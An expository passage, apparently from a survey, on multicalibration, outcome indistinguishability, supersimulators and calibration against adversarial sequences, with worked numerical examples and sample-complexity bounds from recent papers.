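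If the number of groups stays fixed while ε shrinks, the number of samples needed drops back to 1/ε². Group membership divides the population into at most 2^|G| cells, and the agent can predict the average outcome in each. In the example with four types of borrower, membership in the two groups identifies the type, so the agent could have skipped the repairs and averaged the outcomes for each type. With 20 overlapping groups, the agent may have to estimate averages for about a million cells.

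These results replace much weaker bounds. In the method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the set of cases at each price depends on earlier repairs, which depend on the sample, so chance patterns in the data can influence later audits. Collecting a new sample for every repair would avoid this but take far more data, so they instead add noise to the audit's answers. The noise, a technique from differential privacy, limits how much an answer can reveal about any one person in the data. Their bound is of order log|C|/(α^5.5 · γ^1.5). With a tolerance of 0.05 and groups of at least 1%, that is about 14 billion times the logarithm of the number of groups. In the new measure it corresponds to 1/ε⁷ outcomes. Later methods reduced this to 1/ε⁴ and then 1/ε³, but their predictors were randomised, and the only earlier lower bound for randomised predictors was 1/ε².

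A randomised predictor, which draws its prediction at random for each case, can pass a calibration test that it would fail if its random choices were fixed. Noarov and Roth (2026) give an example in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. There are two equally common kinds of case, and the event never happens in the first kind and always happens in the second. The predictor gives the first kind 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 otherwise, and it gives the second kind 2/3 with probability 2/3 and 1/3 otherwise. The second kind makes up one third of the cases that receive 1/3 and two thirds of the cases that receive 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if we draw one prediction for each kind and use it for every case of that kind, the calibration error is at least 1/6 whatever the draws.

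Randomising is especially awkward for an agent that posts prices, because it may quote 1/3 and 2/3 for the same ticket at different times. A bettor who buys at 1/3 and sells at 2/3 gains 1/3 for certain.

Noarov and Roth prove that randomising isn't necessary. Their algorithm counts how often each kind of case appears in a sample and computes a confidence interval for its true rate, which is narrow for common kinds and wide for rare ones. It then learns a randomised predictor that must stay close to these intervals, and fixes the coin tosses. In the example, both kinds are common, so both predictions must already be close to 0 or 1. Fixing a coin toss does little harm for rare kinds, because each kind contributes little to the error. The resulting fixed predictor needs about 1/ε³ + log|G|/ε² outcomes, while the best earlier bound for fixed predictors was about 1/ε⁶. For any finite list of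 N tests that use the case, the prediction and the outcome, the algorithm needs about log N/ε² outcomes. For all circuits of size 10,000 and a tolerance of 0.01, this is roughly 2 billion outcomes, which is a lot of data but far less than the number of circuits.

An agent can use less data by accepting a weaker standard, calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires multiaccuracy on every group but calibration only on the population as a whole. In the example with four types, this standard is enough to single out the true rates. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, determine how many outcomes it needs. Nobody had previously shown that it needs fewer than multicalibration. A randomised predictor needs about log|G|/ε² + 1/ε^2.5 outcomes. A fixed predictor needs about log|G|/ε² + (log|G|)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3), provided that log|G| is at least of order log(1/ε). The direct way to construct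 the fixed predictor can take exponential time. The table assumes that the number of groups grows as a fixed power of 1/ε.

| Requirement | Outcomes needed | With ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration alone | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised predictor | 1/ε^2.5 | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed predictor | 1/ε^(8/3) | 220,000 |
| Multicalibration, randomised or fixed predictor | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |

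The randomised predictor needs fewer outcomes because of how it rounds its predictions. With m possible values for a prediction and n outcomes, the error from learning is about √(m/n). Rounding each prediction to the nearest value adds an error of about 1/m. The two errors are equal when n = m³, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ outcomes. The randomised predictor rounds up or down at random, keeping the average prediction the same. If the values are spaced to suit the predictions, most of the rounding errors cancel and only about 1/m² remains. The two errors are then equal when n = m⁵, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε^2.5 outcomes.

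An agent needs more data if it must predict several linked properties of one outcome, such as its mean and variance. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) considers k properties, each defined relative to the ones before it, and requires calibration among cases that share all k predictions. For k of 2 or more, this takes about 1/ε^(k+2) outcomes. Predicting the mean, variance and skewness of patients' hospital stays therefore takes about 1/ε⁵ outcomes, or 10 billion when ε = 0.01. Joint calibration is much more demanding than consistency alone. The tests that keep the prices of A, B and "A or B" nearly additive use only the sign of the gap between the price of "A or B" and the sum of the other two, so there are few of them and they don't require sorting cases by every combination of prices.

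### Learning through an optimisation oracle

The algorithms that reach 1/ε³ go through the groups one by one, which is impossible for very large classes. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) considers a learner that can access the class only through an oracle for empirical risk minimisation, a procedure that takes a list of cases with positive or negative weights and returns the group that fits the weights best. If each weight is the outcome minus the prediction, the oracle returns the group in which a buyer would have gained most. In practice, a good learning program for the class could serve as the oracle.

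The data and computation needed depend on the class's VC dimension d, which is the largest number of cases that the groups can split in every possible way. For a finite class, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups. Okoroafor's algorithm needs about d/ε³ outcomes and d/ε⁶ calls to the oracle, whereas earlier algorithms of this kind needed 1/ε⁷ outcomes or more. A learner that can go through the whole class needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² outcomes. With ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, that learner needs about 100 million outcomes, and Okoroafor's algorithm needs about 10 billion.

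Okoroafor proves that no learner making a polynomial number of oracle calls can avoid the extra cost when d is between about 1/ε and some power of 1/ε. The proof uses classes with hidden parameters that the learner can discover only through the oracle, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for any particular class whose description the learner can read. An agent that knows something useful about its test class may do better.

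Using the resulting predictor takes much less computation than finding it. The predictor draws at random one of about d/ε³ simpler predictors, each of which checks membership in about 1/ε³ groups. At ε = 0.01 that is about a million checks per prediction, each as fast as recognising one group. If the cases can be put in a definite order, the algorithm can also produce a deterministic predictor. The search, the data and the calls to the oracle are needed only once, so a system with large resources could find the predictor and give it to an agent with limited resources.

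Okoroafor also shows that checking a given predictor can be harder than learning a good one. The bettor who defines the multicalibration error chooses one group and whether to buy or sell at each price. For a fixed pattern of buying and selling, one call to the oracle finds the best group, but m prices allow 2ᵐ patterns. Trying them all takes about a million calls for 20 prices and about 10³⁰ for 100 prices. An estimate made with fewer than 4m calls may be wrong by a factor of √m. For some classes where the oracle is fast, estimating the error accurately is NP-hard.

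A stricter error, which lets the bettor choose a different group at each price, is easier to check because each price becomes a separate problem and 2m calls are enough. This error is never smaller than the ordinary one, so if it is small, the predictor is multicalibrated. However, making it small takes about d/ε³ outcomes, even for a learner with unlimited computation.

Coherence has a similar gap. Choosing coherent prices is easy if they may ignore the evidence, but checking whether someone else's prices are coherent is NP-complete. In both cases, the agent can trust its own prices because of how it chose them, even if it couldn't verify the same prices from someone else.

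## Whether an agent can withstand testers stronger than itself

The repair algorithm produces predictors that are much larger than the tests they pass. At a tolerance of 0.01, a predictor may need 75 million operations to pass every test of size 10,000. Each test receives a case, its outcome and its prediction. A bettor the same size as these tests who can also ask the agent for other prices is harder to withstand, and some bettors have more computing power than the agent.

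### Borrowing the agent's computing power

A distinguisher with oracle access can ask for the prediction on any case it chooses. Suppose it can perform 10,000 operations and the predictor uses 75 million for each prediction. By asking for ten predictions, the distinguisher gets the results of 750 million operations, far more than it could perform itself. An agent that quotes a price to anyone who asks gives bettors this kind of access.

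Dwork and colleagues show that the repair algorithm still works when the distinguishers can query the predictor. In each round the distinguishers query the current predictor, so the algorithm doesn't need the final predictor in advance. The argument about squared distance still applies, so at a tolerance of ε the algorithm still makes at most 1/(4ε²) repairs.

When distinguishers can query the predictor, each repair multiplies the predictor's size. To compute the correction, the new circuit runs the distinguisher twice, once for each outcome. If the distinguisher makes q queries, each run needs q copies of the current predictor, and the circuit needs one more copy for the current prediction, so the predictor grows by a factor of about 2q + 1. Without queries, each repair adds only about three times the distinguisher's size. At a tolerance of ε = 0.1 there are at most 25 repairs, so with distinguishers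 of size 10,000 and no queries, the predictor grows to at most about 750,000 operations. With ten queries, it grows by a factor of about 21 at each repair, and 21²⁵ is about 10³³. For distinguishers of size s, the general bound on the predictor's size is s · q^(O(1/ε²)).

With code access, the distinguisher's size may grow as a fixed power of the length of the predictor's description. Each repair then raises the predictor's size to some power. If each repair squared it, a predictor that started with 10,000 operations would have, after 25 repairs, a number of operations about 134 million digits long.

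| What distinguishers of basic size s can do | Size of a predictor that passes |
| --- | --- |
| See the prediction for the case at hand | O(s/ε²) |
| Read the code, with extra size that grows as about the square root of its length | O(s/ε⁴) |
| Ask for q other predictions | s · q^(O(1/ε²)) |
| Read the code, with a size that grows as any fixed power of its length | s^(2^(O(1/ε²))) |

As the second row shows, letting distinguishers read the predictor's code doesn't by itself require a much larger predictor. A distinguisher whose size grows so slowly can't run a large predictor, and a predictor of moderate size can satisfy it. The required size jumps once distinguishers can run the predictor on cases of their choice, either by querying it or by simulating it from its code.

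None of these bounds depends on how complicated the true rates are. The rates determine which distinguisher succeeds in each round and how large the correction is, but the circuit contains only distinguishers, copies of earlier predictors and a few constants. The bounds may still be useless for short records. If records have 100 bits, a table with the true rate for every possible record has about 10³⁰ entries, and a predictor that looks up its answers there passes every test, so a bound of 10³³ is uninformative. If the tolerance stays fixed, the bounds become informative as records get longer, because the table grows exponentially and the query bound only polynomially.

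### A ladder of harder questions

Dwork and colleagues also prove, under plausible assumptions, that some of this growth is unavoidable. They construct a population in which a bettor can use the agent's answers to easy questions to check its answers to harder ones.

The population has m equally common kinds of case, numbered 1 to m. Whether the event happens in a case of kind j depends on a function that is harder to compute than the one for kind j − 1. But anyone who can get answers to questions about kind j − 1 can compute the function for kind j quickly. The distinguisher for kind j gets those answers from the predictor, so it can work out whether the event should have happened without computing a hard function from scratch. It then compares this with the outcome it sees.

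The main example is counting cliques. In a network of n people, a clique is a group in which everyone knows everyone else, and rung j concerns the number of cliques with j members. To count cliques of three, we can count, for each person, the pairs of acquaintances who know each other. The sum of these counts includes every clique of three times, once for each member. Suppose that A, B, C and D all know one another, and E knows only A and B. The acquaintances of A, B, C, D and E contain 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1 such pairs. The total is 15, so there are five cliques of three. In the same way, n questions about cliques of nine, one about each person's acquaintances, are enough to count the cliques of ten.

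Each distinguisher runs in roughly n³ steps, whatever its rung. With 1,000 people that is about a billion steps, whereas counting cliques of ten by checking every group would mean checking about 2.6 × 10²³ groups. The fastest known counting methods are faster than checking every group, but the exponent in their running time still grows in proportion to the size of the clique, and most researchers expect that no method can avoid this.

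A count is a number, but a predictor deals with events that either happen or don't. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a random selection of binary digit positions to each case, and the event happens if the count has an odd number of ones in those positions. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so if the first and last digits are selected, there are two ones and the event doesn't happen. A distinguisher can recover a whole count by querying one digit at a time.

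A predictor can also pass a test and still be wrong about a few cases, and a distinguisher on the next rung might query exactly those. A method that Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum published in 2018 solves this by replacing a question about one network with questions about several random-looking ones. It usually recovers the right answer as long as the predictor is right about most networks of that kind. The distinguisher repeats this and takes a majority vote, so errors don't build up from rung to rung. A predictor that passes every test within 1/(100m) must, after rounding to 0 or 1, be right about at least 94% of the cases on every rung.

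The top rung gives the lower bound. A predictor that is correct on 94% of the cases there would let us count cliques of m people in any network with a little extra work. So if counting them takes about n^(cm) steps for some constant c, no predictor much faster than this can pass. An agent that gives useless answers on the lower rungs would also fail the tests there. In this population, passing the tests of quick distinguishers takes about as much computation as calculating the true rates.

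The exponent must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance, while the repair algorithm guarantees an exponent of order 1/ε². At a tolerance of 0.001, the ladder has ten rungs, but the repair algorithm may need 250,000 rounds. Counting single people or pairs is easy, so the theorem as stated gives no useful bound at a tolerance of 0.01, where the ladder has one rung, and starts to matter only at about 0.003. The factor of 100 can probably be tightened, but the theorem is about what happens as the tolerance shrinks.

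A companion result needs only the weaker assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE. BPP is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time using random coin tosses, with a small chance of error. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Under this assumption, there is a population and a set of polynomial-time distinguishers with query access such that no polynomial-time predictor passes all their tests. But the tolerance must shrink as records get longer, and calculating the outcomes in this population can take exponential time. In the clique example, the tolerance is constant for a fixed number of rungs, and Nature runs in polynomial time.

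Dwork and colleagues call the difficulty of the higher access levels the most surprising and "potentially-disturbing" aspect of their results. They conclude that if courts use risk scores, auditors should be able to query the program that produces them as well as see past predictions, because an auditor with limited computing power may be able to run much stronger tests by making queries. The proof shows this only for populations constructed so that a hard question reduces to several easier questions of the same kind, and nothing suggests that reoffending or loan repayment has this structure. The construction seems less artificial for an agent that prices mathematical claims, since hard mathematical questions often do reduce this way.

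### Why a predictor may have to outgrow its tests

The ladder depends on queries. Without them, a predictor of size O(s/ε²) can pass every test of size s. That predictor is still larger than the tests, which raises the question of whether it has to be.

Complexity theorists had studied this question before multiaccuracy had a name. In 2009, Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved a theorem known as the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, state it for any function g from records to numbers between 0 and 1 and any class of tests f with values between −1 and 1. For every δ > 0 there is a function h, the simulator, such that every test in the class satisfies

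|E[f(x) · (g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ δ.

If g(x) is the true rate, h(x) the price and f(x) the stake, this means that no bettor in the class gains more than δ per case on average. The lemma's h is the sum of fewer than 2/δ² of the tests or their negatives, each multiplied by δ/2, with the total cut off at 0 and 1. With δ = 0.01, h uses fewer than 20,000 tests, each moving the price by at most 0.005. In fairness terms, the lemma means that a multiaccurate predictor always exists and needn't be much more complex than its tests.

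The name comes from Endre Szemerédi's 1975 theorem that the members of any large network can be split into a limited number of parts so that the links between most pairs of parts look random. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* makes the connection with prediction exact. Each case is a pair of people, and the event to be predicted is that they know each other. Each test picks out the pairs with one person in a set A and the other in a set B. Strictly multicalibrated predictors then correspond to Szemerédi's partitions, and multiaccurate ones correspond to a weaker kind of partition due to Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan.

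In cryptography, a defender can use less computation than its attackers. A pseudorandom generator with a fixed polynomial running time fools every polynomial-time distinguisher, even one that runs far longer than the generator. The hidden parities are a more extreme case, since a constant prediction of 0.5 takes no computation. These examples don't show that every population has such a small predictor.

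Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan gave two counterexamples, and Dwork and Tankala explain one of them. The true rates, all 0 or 1, are drawn at random from a family of functions in which any K values behave like independent coin tosses, with K a little larger than the predictor's size s. The chance that any particular predictor does much better than guessing is so small that the sum of these chances over all predictors of size s is still small. So for most choices of the rates, every predictor of size s does little better than predicting 0.5 for everyone. But if records are n bits long, a circuit only about n times larger than the predictor, apart from logarithmic factors, can compute the rates exactly. A bettor with such a circuit buys every ticket that will pay, sells every ticket that won't, and gains nearly 0.5 per ticket. With records of 100 bits, a predictor of a million operations can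 lose badly to a bettor with something over 100 million.

Yi-Hsiu Chen, Kai-Min Chung and Jyun-Jie Liao proved another kind of limit in 2018. A simulator that uses the tests as black boxes, running them without any other knowledge of how they work, must call them at least on the order of 1/ε² times. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* applies this result to multiaccurate predictors and concludes that they have nothing analogous to a pseudorandom generator, that is, no small predictor that passes the tests of all polynomial-size distinguishers. This conclusion concerns what a method can guarantee in every population, and such a predictor does exist for the population of hidden parities.

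### Choosing the size after the population

Dwork and Tankala show that a predictor, which they call a supersimulator, can nevertheless pass tests far larger than itself. For any yes-or-no function g on records of n bits, any power k and any tolerance ε, there is a size s and a predictor of size at most s that passes every test of size sᵏ to within ε. The size s depends on g, but it always lies between n and n^(k^(O(1/ε²))), and this upper limit is the same for every g.

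The supersimulator result is consistent with the counterexample because the two fix the predictor's size and the true rates in a different order. In the counterexample, we fix the size first and then find true rates that defeat every predictor of that size. With supersimulators, the true rates come first, and we choose the size afterward. Against the rates in the counterexample, we can choose a predictor about n times larger, which computes the rates exactly and so passes every test of any size.

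No true rates can make the predictor fail at every size. We start with a small predictor of size S and check whether any test of size Sᵏ has an advantage above ε. If none does, we stop. If one does, we use it to repair the predictor, which makes the predictor somewhat larger than Sᵏ, and then check again with tests whose size is the k-th power of the new size. The limit on the number of repairs still holds, so at a tolerance of 0.1 the predictor must pass at one of the first 26 sizes. To make it fail for as long as possible, the true rates would need a substantial new pattern at each successive scale.

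The ladder of cliques comes close to doing this. If the tolerance is small enough for the tests to matter on every rung, each time a predictor can handle one rung, somewhat larger tests expose it on the next. It escapes exposure only at the top, when it can calculate the true rates on nearly all cases.

Dwork and Tankala trace the idea back to the theorem on code access, because a distinguisher that reads a predictor's whole description and can run it is larger than the predictor. Their version doesn't depend on access, since a test large enough to compute the predictions doesn't need to be given them. A predictor that passes sufficiently larger tests is therefore also calibrated and multicalibrated, after slight rounding. If the tests are at least about q times the predictor's size, it also withstands distinguishers that make q queries.

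Supersimulators have already proved useful, even though nobody can choose their size in advance. Suppose an observer sees several files that all come from one of two sources and must say which. With unlimited computation, the best possible success rate depends only on the statistics of the two sources. Dwork and Tankala prove that there is a size at which the best observer limited to that size does almost exactly as well as an unlimited observer would on two substitute sources, each indistinguishable from its original by tests of that size. An earlier theorem, based on multicalibration, needed two sizes, one for the upper bound and one for the lower.

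For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala's general result gives an upper bound of about n to the power 10³⁰⁰ on the predictor's size. A table of the true rates for all n-bit records has 2ⁿ entries, which exceeds this bound only if records have more than about 10³⁰³ bits. For any record that could physically exist, the table therefore gives a better bound.

The bound is more meaningful if the predictor only has to pass tests twice its own size. Each repair then multiplies its size by about five, so 25 repairs multiply it by 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. A predictor that starts with 100 operations stays below about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is still far too large to build but much smaller than a table for records of 100 bits. This is the worst case, and the algorithm might stop after a handful of repairs in a population with few patterns.

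A stronger tester can still win something, since the tolerance of 0.1 lets a bettor gain up to 0.1 per ticket. A second construction by Dwork and Tankala produces two predictors that are close to each other on average. The first passes tests much larger than the second predictor, within a tolerance that shrinks as fast as we like as the second predictor grows. But these tests need not be larger than the first predictor, and the second is only guaranteed to pass them within a fixed tolerance.

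Whether a bounded agent can withstand stronger testers depends on who chooses its size. A designer who can keep adding computing power until the tests stop succeeding will reach a size at which the agent withstands much stronger testers, provided the designer can also find the successful tests, which takes more computing power than the agent has. An agent with fixed computing power has no such guarantee. It may face a population like the one in the counterexample, where a bettor with a hundred times its resources can take nearly everything. It also can't easily tell whether it does, because it would have to run or search through larger tests to find out whether they would succeed.

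### An agent that outspends its bettors

In logical induction, the agent is stronger than its testers. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues simulates the traders it has to defeat, and its search for prices may take exponentially many checks, so it does much more computation than any one trader. The traders also read the agent's prices without computing them, as distinguishers with query access do. This algorithm supports the claim that an agent can learn to withstand bettors weaker than itself, even when they use its own prices against it, but it gives no reason to expect the same of an agent with less computing power than its bettors.

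The definitions make the extra computation unavoidable. Suppose some program satisfied the criterion and calculated each day's prices in polynomial time. A polynomial-time trader could run the same program and know in advance which of the self-referential sentences are true, since each is true exactly when its own price is below 0.5. The trader could gain at least 0.5 on each sentence. If it waited for each one to settle before trading again, it would never risk more than 0.5, and its total gains would grow without limit.

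The rule that a trader's orders must vary continuously with prices doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how a trader reacts to the posted prices, and this trader has worked out its order in advance. The only defence is for the prices to require more computation than any trader can do, so a logical inductor can't run in polynomial time if its traders do.

No supersimulator could withstand a bettor who can run it when the event depends on its own price either, because the bettor can compute the price and so know the outcome. A supersimulator's guarantee covers events that Nature fixes without regard to the predictor, and running the predictor tells a bettor nothing about those events except what the predictor expects.

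## Whether the guarantee survives events chosen by an opponent

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability assume a population whose true rates don't depend on the agent's predictions. This assumption may fail for an agent that posts prices in public, because its forecasts can influence voters, depositors and investors, and a bettor might even be able to bring an event about. The worst case is a game played over many days. Each day the agent announces a probability, and an opponent who knows the agent's method and all its past forecasts decides whether the event happens. The agent sees the result before making its next forecast.

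### A rule that defeats every predictable forecaster

Suppose the opponent makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5, as with the self-referential sentences in logical induction. Errors at the same forecast value all have the same sign, so they never cancel. If a ticket pays 1 when the event happens and is priced at the forecast, a bettor who buys every ticket priced below 0.5 and sells all the others gains at least 0.5 per ticket, however much computing power the agent has.

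The agent can make its failure hard to notice. If it alternates between 0.49 and 0.50, the event happens on every day with a forecast of 0.49 and on none of the others. It therefore happens on half of the days, while the average forecast is 0.495, and only someone who looks at the two forecasts separately will see anything wrong. The agent can avoid failing either by hiding its exact forecast until the opponent has chosen or by settling for tests that can't tell 0.49 from 0.50.

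Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, used a rule of this kind to show that no coherent forecaster is calibrated on every sequence of events. Dawid had proved a few years earlier that a coherent forecaster must be certain that its own forecasts will turn out to be calibrated, but he thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent forecaster would be calibrated on every sequence. The opponent only needs a rule that gives the event a probability f(x) when the forecast is x, where f(x) never equals x. For example, the opponent could add 0.5 to any forecast up to 0.5 and replace any higher forecast x with 1 − x. It then rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.3 and about 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.7, but the forecaster remains certain that it will be calibrated in the long run.

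Such a forecaster also can't correct itself without giving up some coherence, as Dawid had pointed out. A coherent forecaster's initial beliefs already determine what it will forecast after every possible history. The desert forecaster should lower its forecast of rain from 0.9 after a dry year, but this would contradict its initial beliefs.

### Computable calibration

Dawid's own standard, computable calibration, requires forecasts to be calibrated on every set of days that a program can pick out from what is known beforehand. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid 1985) proves that any two sequences of forecasts that meet this standard must agree in the long run. Suppose two programs both met it, but one program's forecast was more than 0.1 above the other's on infinitely many days. A program could pick out those days, so the frequency of the event on them would have to match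 both programs' average forecasts, which is impossible because the averages differ by more than 0.1. Dawid concluded that we can regard the agreed values as the correct, objective probabilities for that sequence, relative to the information that the forecasters use. His theory doesn't need repeated trials of the same event.

But no single program meets the criterion on every sequence. For any forecasting program, an opponent can make the event happen exactly when the program's forecast is below 0.5. A second program can run the first, work out each day's outcome and forecast 0 or 1 with no errors. The objective probabilities for this sequence are therefore computable, but the first program's forecasts never match them. Dawid went as far as to call inductive inference impossible in the title of his reply to Oakes.

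### Hiding the coin toss

The opponent's rule works only if the opponent can predict the forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomizes can bring the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as desired, whatever the sequence of events. The opponent may know the method and the probability of each possible forecast, and may react to all past forecasts, but must choose today's outcome before the forecaster draws today's forecast.

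Suppose the agent uses only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each forecast it keeps a tally of the number of events that happened on days it gave that forecast, minus the number it predicted for those days. After 20 days at 0.4 with 10 events, the tally is 10 − 8 = 2. After 20 days at 0.5 with 8 events, the tally is 8 − 10 = −2. Today the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.4 and 0.5.

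| Opponent's choice | If the agent draws 0.4 | If the agent draws 0.5 | Average change in total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event happens | Tally moves 0.6 away from zero | Tally moves 0.5 towards zero | +0.05 |
| Event doesn't happen | Tally moves 0.4 towards zero | Tally moves 0.5 away from zero | +0.05 |

Whatever the opponent does, the total error grows by 0.05 on average, or 0.005 if the forecasts are 0.01 apart. An opponent who could see the toss would add at least 0.5 every day.

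If a forecast's tally is exactly zero, the agent can use that forecast. Otherwise, it can always find two neighbouring forecasts with tallies of opposite sign, because the tally at 0 is never negative and the tally at 1 is never positive. A complete method also has to weight the toss when the two tallies differ in size and take care with tallies close to zero.

Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration* (2011) gives a shorter proof that such a method exists. Suppose the opponent had to reveal a strategy first, including the probabilities of any random choices. The forecaster could then calculate the true probability for each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest allowed forecast, and would be nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem of game theory, if a player can secure a result by responding to any random strategy the other player reveals, some random strategy secures the same result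 without that knowledge. The proof doesn't give a practical method, because even for ten days and eleven possible forecasts, the forecaster has about 10¹⁰⁶⁵ plans to choose among.

Randomising helps only if the opponent must choose the outcome before seeing the forecast, which is a strong assumption when the agent publishes its prices before the event. Defensive forecasting needs no randomisation, but it guarantees success only on tests that vary continuously with the price, as the traders in logical induction do. The agent combines these tests into a single stake and looks for a price at which the stake is zero.

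### Passing without knowing the weather

The randomising forecaster is calibrated although it knows nothing about the weather. Calibration alone is weak evidence of knowledge, since always announcing the overall average achieves it. If dry and wet days alternate, forecasts of 0.1 on dry days and 0.9 on wet days are miscalibrated but far more useful than a constant 0.5. Testing calibration on more sets of days might expose the forecaster's ignorance. In an example from Foster and Vohra's survey, pairs of dry days alternate with pairs of wet days. A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days, but not on the days that follow two dry days, which are always wet.

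A checking rule uses the past to decide which days to mark, and a forecaster passes if its forecasts are calibrated on the marked days. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) studied rules that use only past outcomes. *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, 2003) allowed rules that also use the forecast. For any list of such rules, even an infinite one, it constructed a randomised forecaster that passes all of them on every sequence of events. The list can include every rule that a computer program could apply, so no program that compares forecasts with frequencies will refute this forecaster in the long run. The guarantee doesn't specify how long calibration takes for a particular rule. *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2011) proved that calibrated strategies also exist for infinite families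 of rules with limited complexity, such as those with finite VC dimension.

Sandroni's 2003 theorem extends the problem to any test that ends after a fixed number of days. If the test accepts the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, whatever they are, then a forecaster who knows nothing about them can pass at least 95% of the time by randomising its forecasts, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

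The proof uses the minimax theorem again. If Nature revealed its strategy, the forecaster could announce the true probabilities, and the test would accept them 95% of the time. Nature gains nothing by randomising among probability distributions, because a lottery over distributions is itself a distribution, which the forecaster could announce. Keeping the test secret doesn't help either, because the forecaster can treat a random choice among several tests as a single test, which accepts the truth 95% of the time if each of them does.

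Passing a test that accepts every truth therefore doesn't by itself show that a forecaster knows anything. Foster and Vohra say the theorem counts against the idea that we can verify a theory on purely empirical grounds. That seems right for a forecaster with unlimited computing power, judged on one sequence by someone with no prior knowledge, but each of these conditions matters.

### What an ignorant forecaster can't fake

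The most relevant condition for bounded agents is computing power. In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a test that runs in time proportional to the length of the sequence, yet an ignorant forecaster can pass it only by factoring large numbers. The test treats the outcomes as a number followed by a list of its factors. If the list is correct, the test rejects any forecaster that didn't give the sequence a high probability.

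Suppose the first eleven outcomes spell out 1591 in binary and the rest spell out its factors, 37 and 43. To pass, a forecaster must predict the second part from the first. The true probabilities usually pass, because correct sequences rarely occur when their true probability is low. With numbers of several hundred digits, a process that starts from the factors can easily generate correct sequences, but a forecaster that doesn't know the factors would have to find them itself.

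So an ignorant forecaster may need far more computing power than the test it passes. Foster and Vohra conclude that we should be sceptical when a complicated forecaster passes a simple test. The same advice applies to the repair algorithm, which builds predictors much larger than their tests. But an ignorant predictor can't pass when the population is fixed, as we'll see below.

A test can also catch ignorant forecasters by checking what they would have forecast if events had gone differently. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that such a test can still accept the truth with high probability. It needs no deadline for acceptance, but it must reject within a finite time, which can be extremely long. Without these counterfactual forecasts, their impossibility result applies, even to tests with no deadline for acceptance. The difference resembles the one between distinguishers that see only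 the predictions made and those that can query the predictor about other cases.

A judge can also use prior knowledge, for example by assuming that the weather follows patterns someone could learn from a limited amount of data. A test can then catch ignorant forecasters, but it also rejects some true theories outside the assumed class. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed comparing forecasters by checking whether each is calibrated on the days picked out by the others' forecasts, and proved that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing.

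Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply to audits of a fixed population, because the predictor is final before the auditor draws a fresh sample. His ignorant forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, so it can keep its record balanced. In the earlier example of two groups with true rates of 0.7 and 0.3, a predictor must give averages near 0.7 in the first group and near 0.3 in the second to pass. A method that had seen no outcomes couldn't guarantee this, because the rates could just as well have been the other way round.

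Passing such an audit is therefore evidence of knowledge, but only of what the tests measure, such as the average rate in each group at each price. The evidence covers only the audited population, and doesn't extend to new rates if they change after the audit.

### How fast the error can shrink

An agent that does receive each outcome before its next forecast can aim for multicalibration against an opponent. Each day t has a record xₜ, a forecast pₜ and an outcome yₜ. A group g assigns 1 to the days that belong to it and 0 to the rest, and it may depend on the forecast as well as the record. The cumulative error of the group over T days is

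Err(g) = Σᵥ |Σ g(xₜ, pₜ) · (pₜ − yₜ)|,

where the inner sum covers the days with forecast v. The multicalibration error is the largest Err(g) over all groups in the class. Dividing it by T gives an average error that we can compare with a tolerance ε.

The best possible rate comes from the same balance between rounding error and chance error as in a fixed population. If the agent knew the opponent's strategy, it could forecast the true probability each day, rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/m. Over T days, rounding would add at most about T/m to the total error, and chance would add about √(mT). These are equal when m = T^(1/3), which makes each of them T^(2/3). For a million days, this means about 100 different forecasts and a total error on the order of 10,000, or 0.01 per day.

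The rounding is essential. If the true probability were slightly different every day and the agent announced it exactly, each forecast would occur only once, so the errors could not cancel. The measured error would grow in proportion to T even though every forecast was correct.

Two teams proved in 2025 that an agent facing an opponent can achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors, with an extra factor of √log|G| for |G| groups. That factor stays small even if the number of groups grows as a power of T. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no method can do better in general, and that this limit can apply with as few as three groups.

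In the proof, each day's record contains the true probability, which cycles through evenly spaced values between 1/4 and 3/4, and the outcome is a coin toss with that probability. The opponent doesn't react to the agent. Although the agent knows the true probability every day, it might still prefer to announce a different one. Suppose that, on the days with a forecast of 0.5, 20 more events than predicted have happened by chance. The agent could cancel this surplus by announcing 0.5 on 200 days when the true probability is 0.4, because those days would produce about 20 fewer events than predicted.

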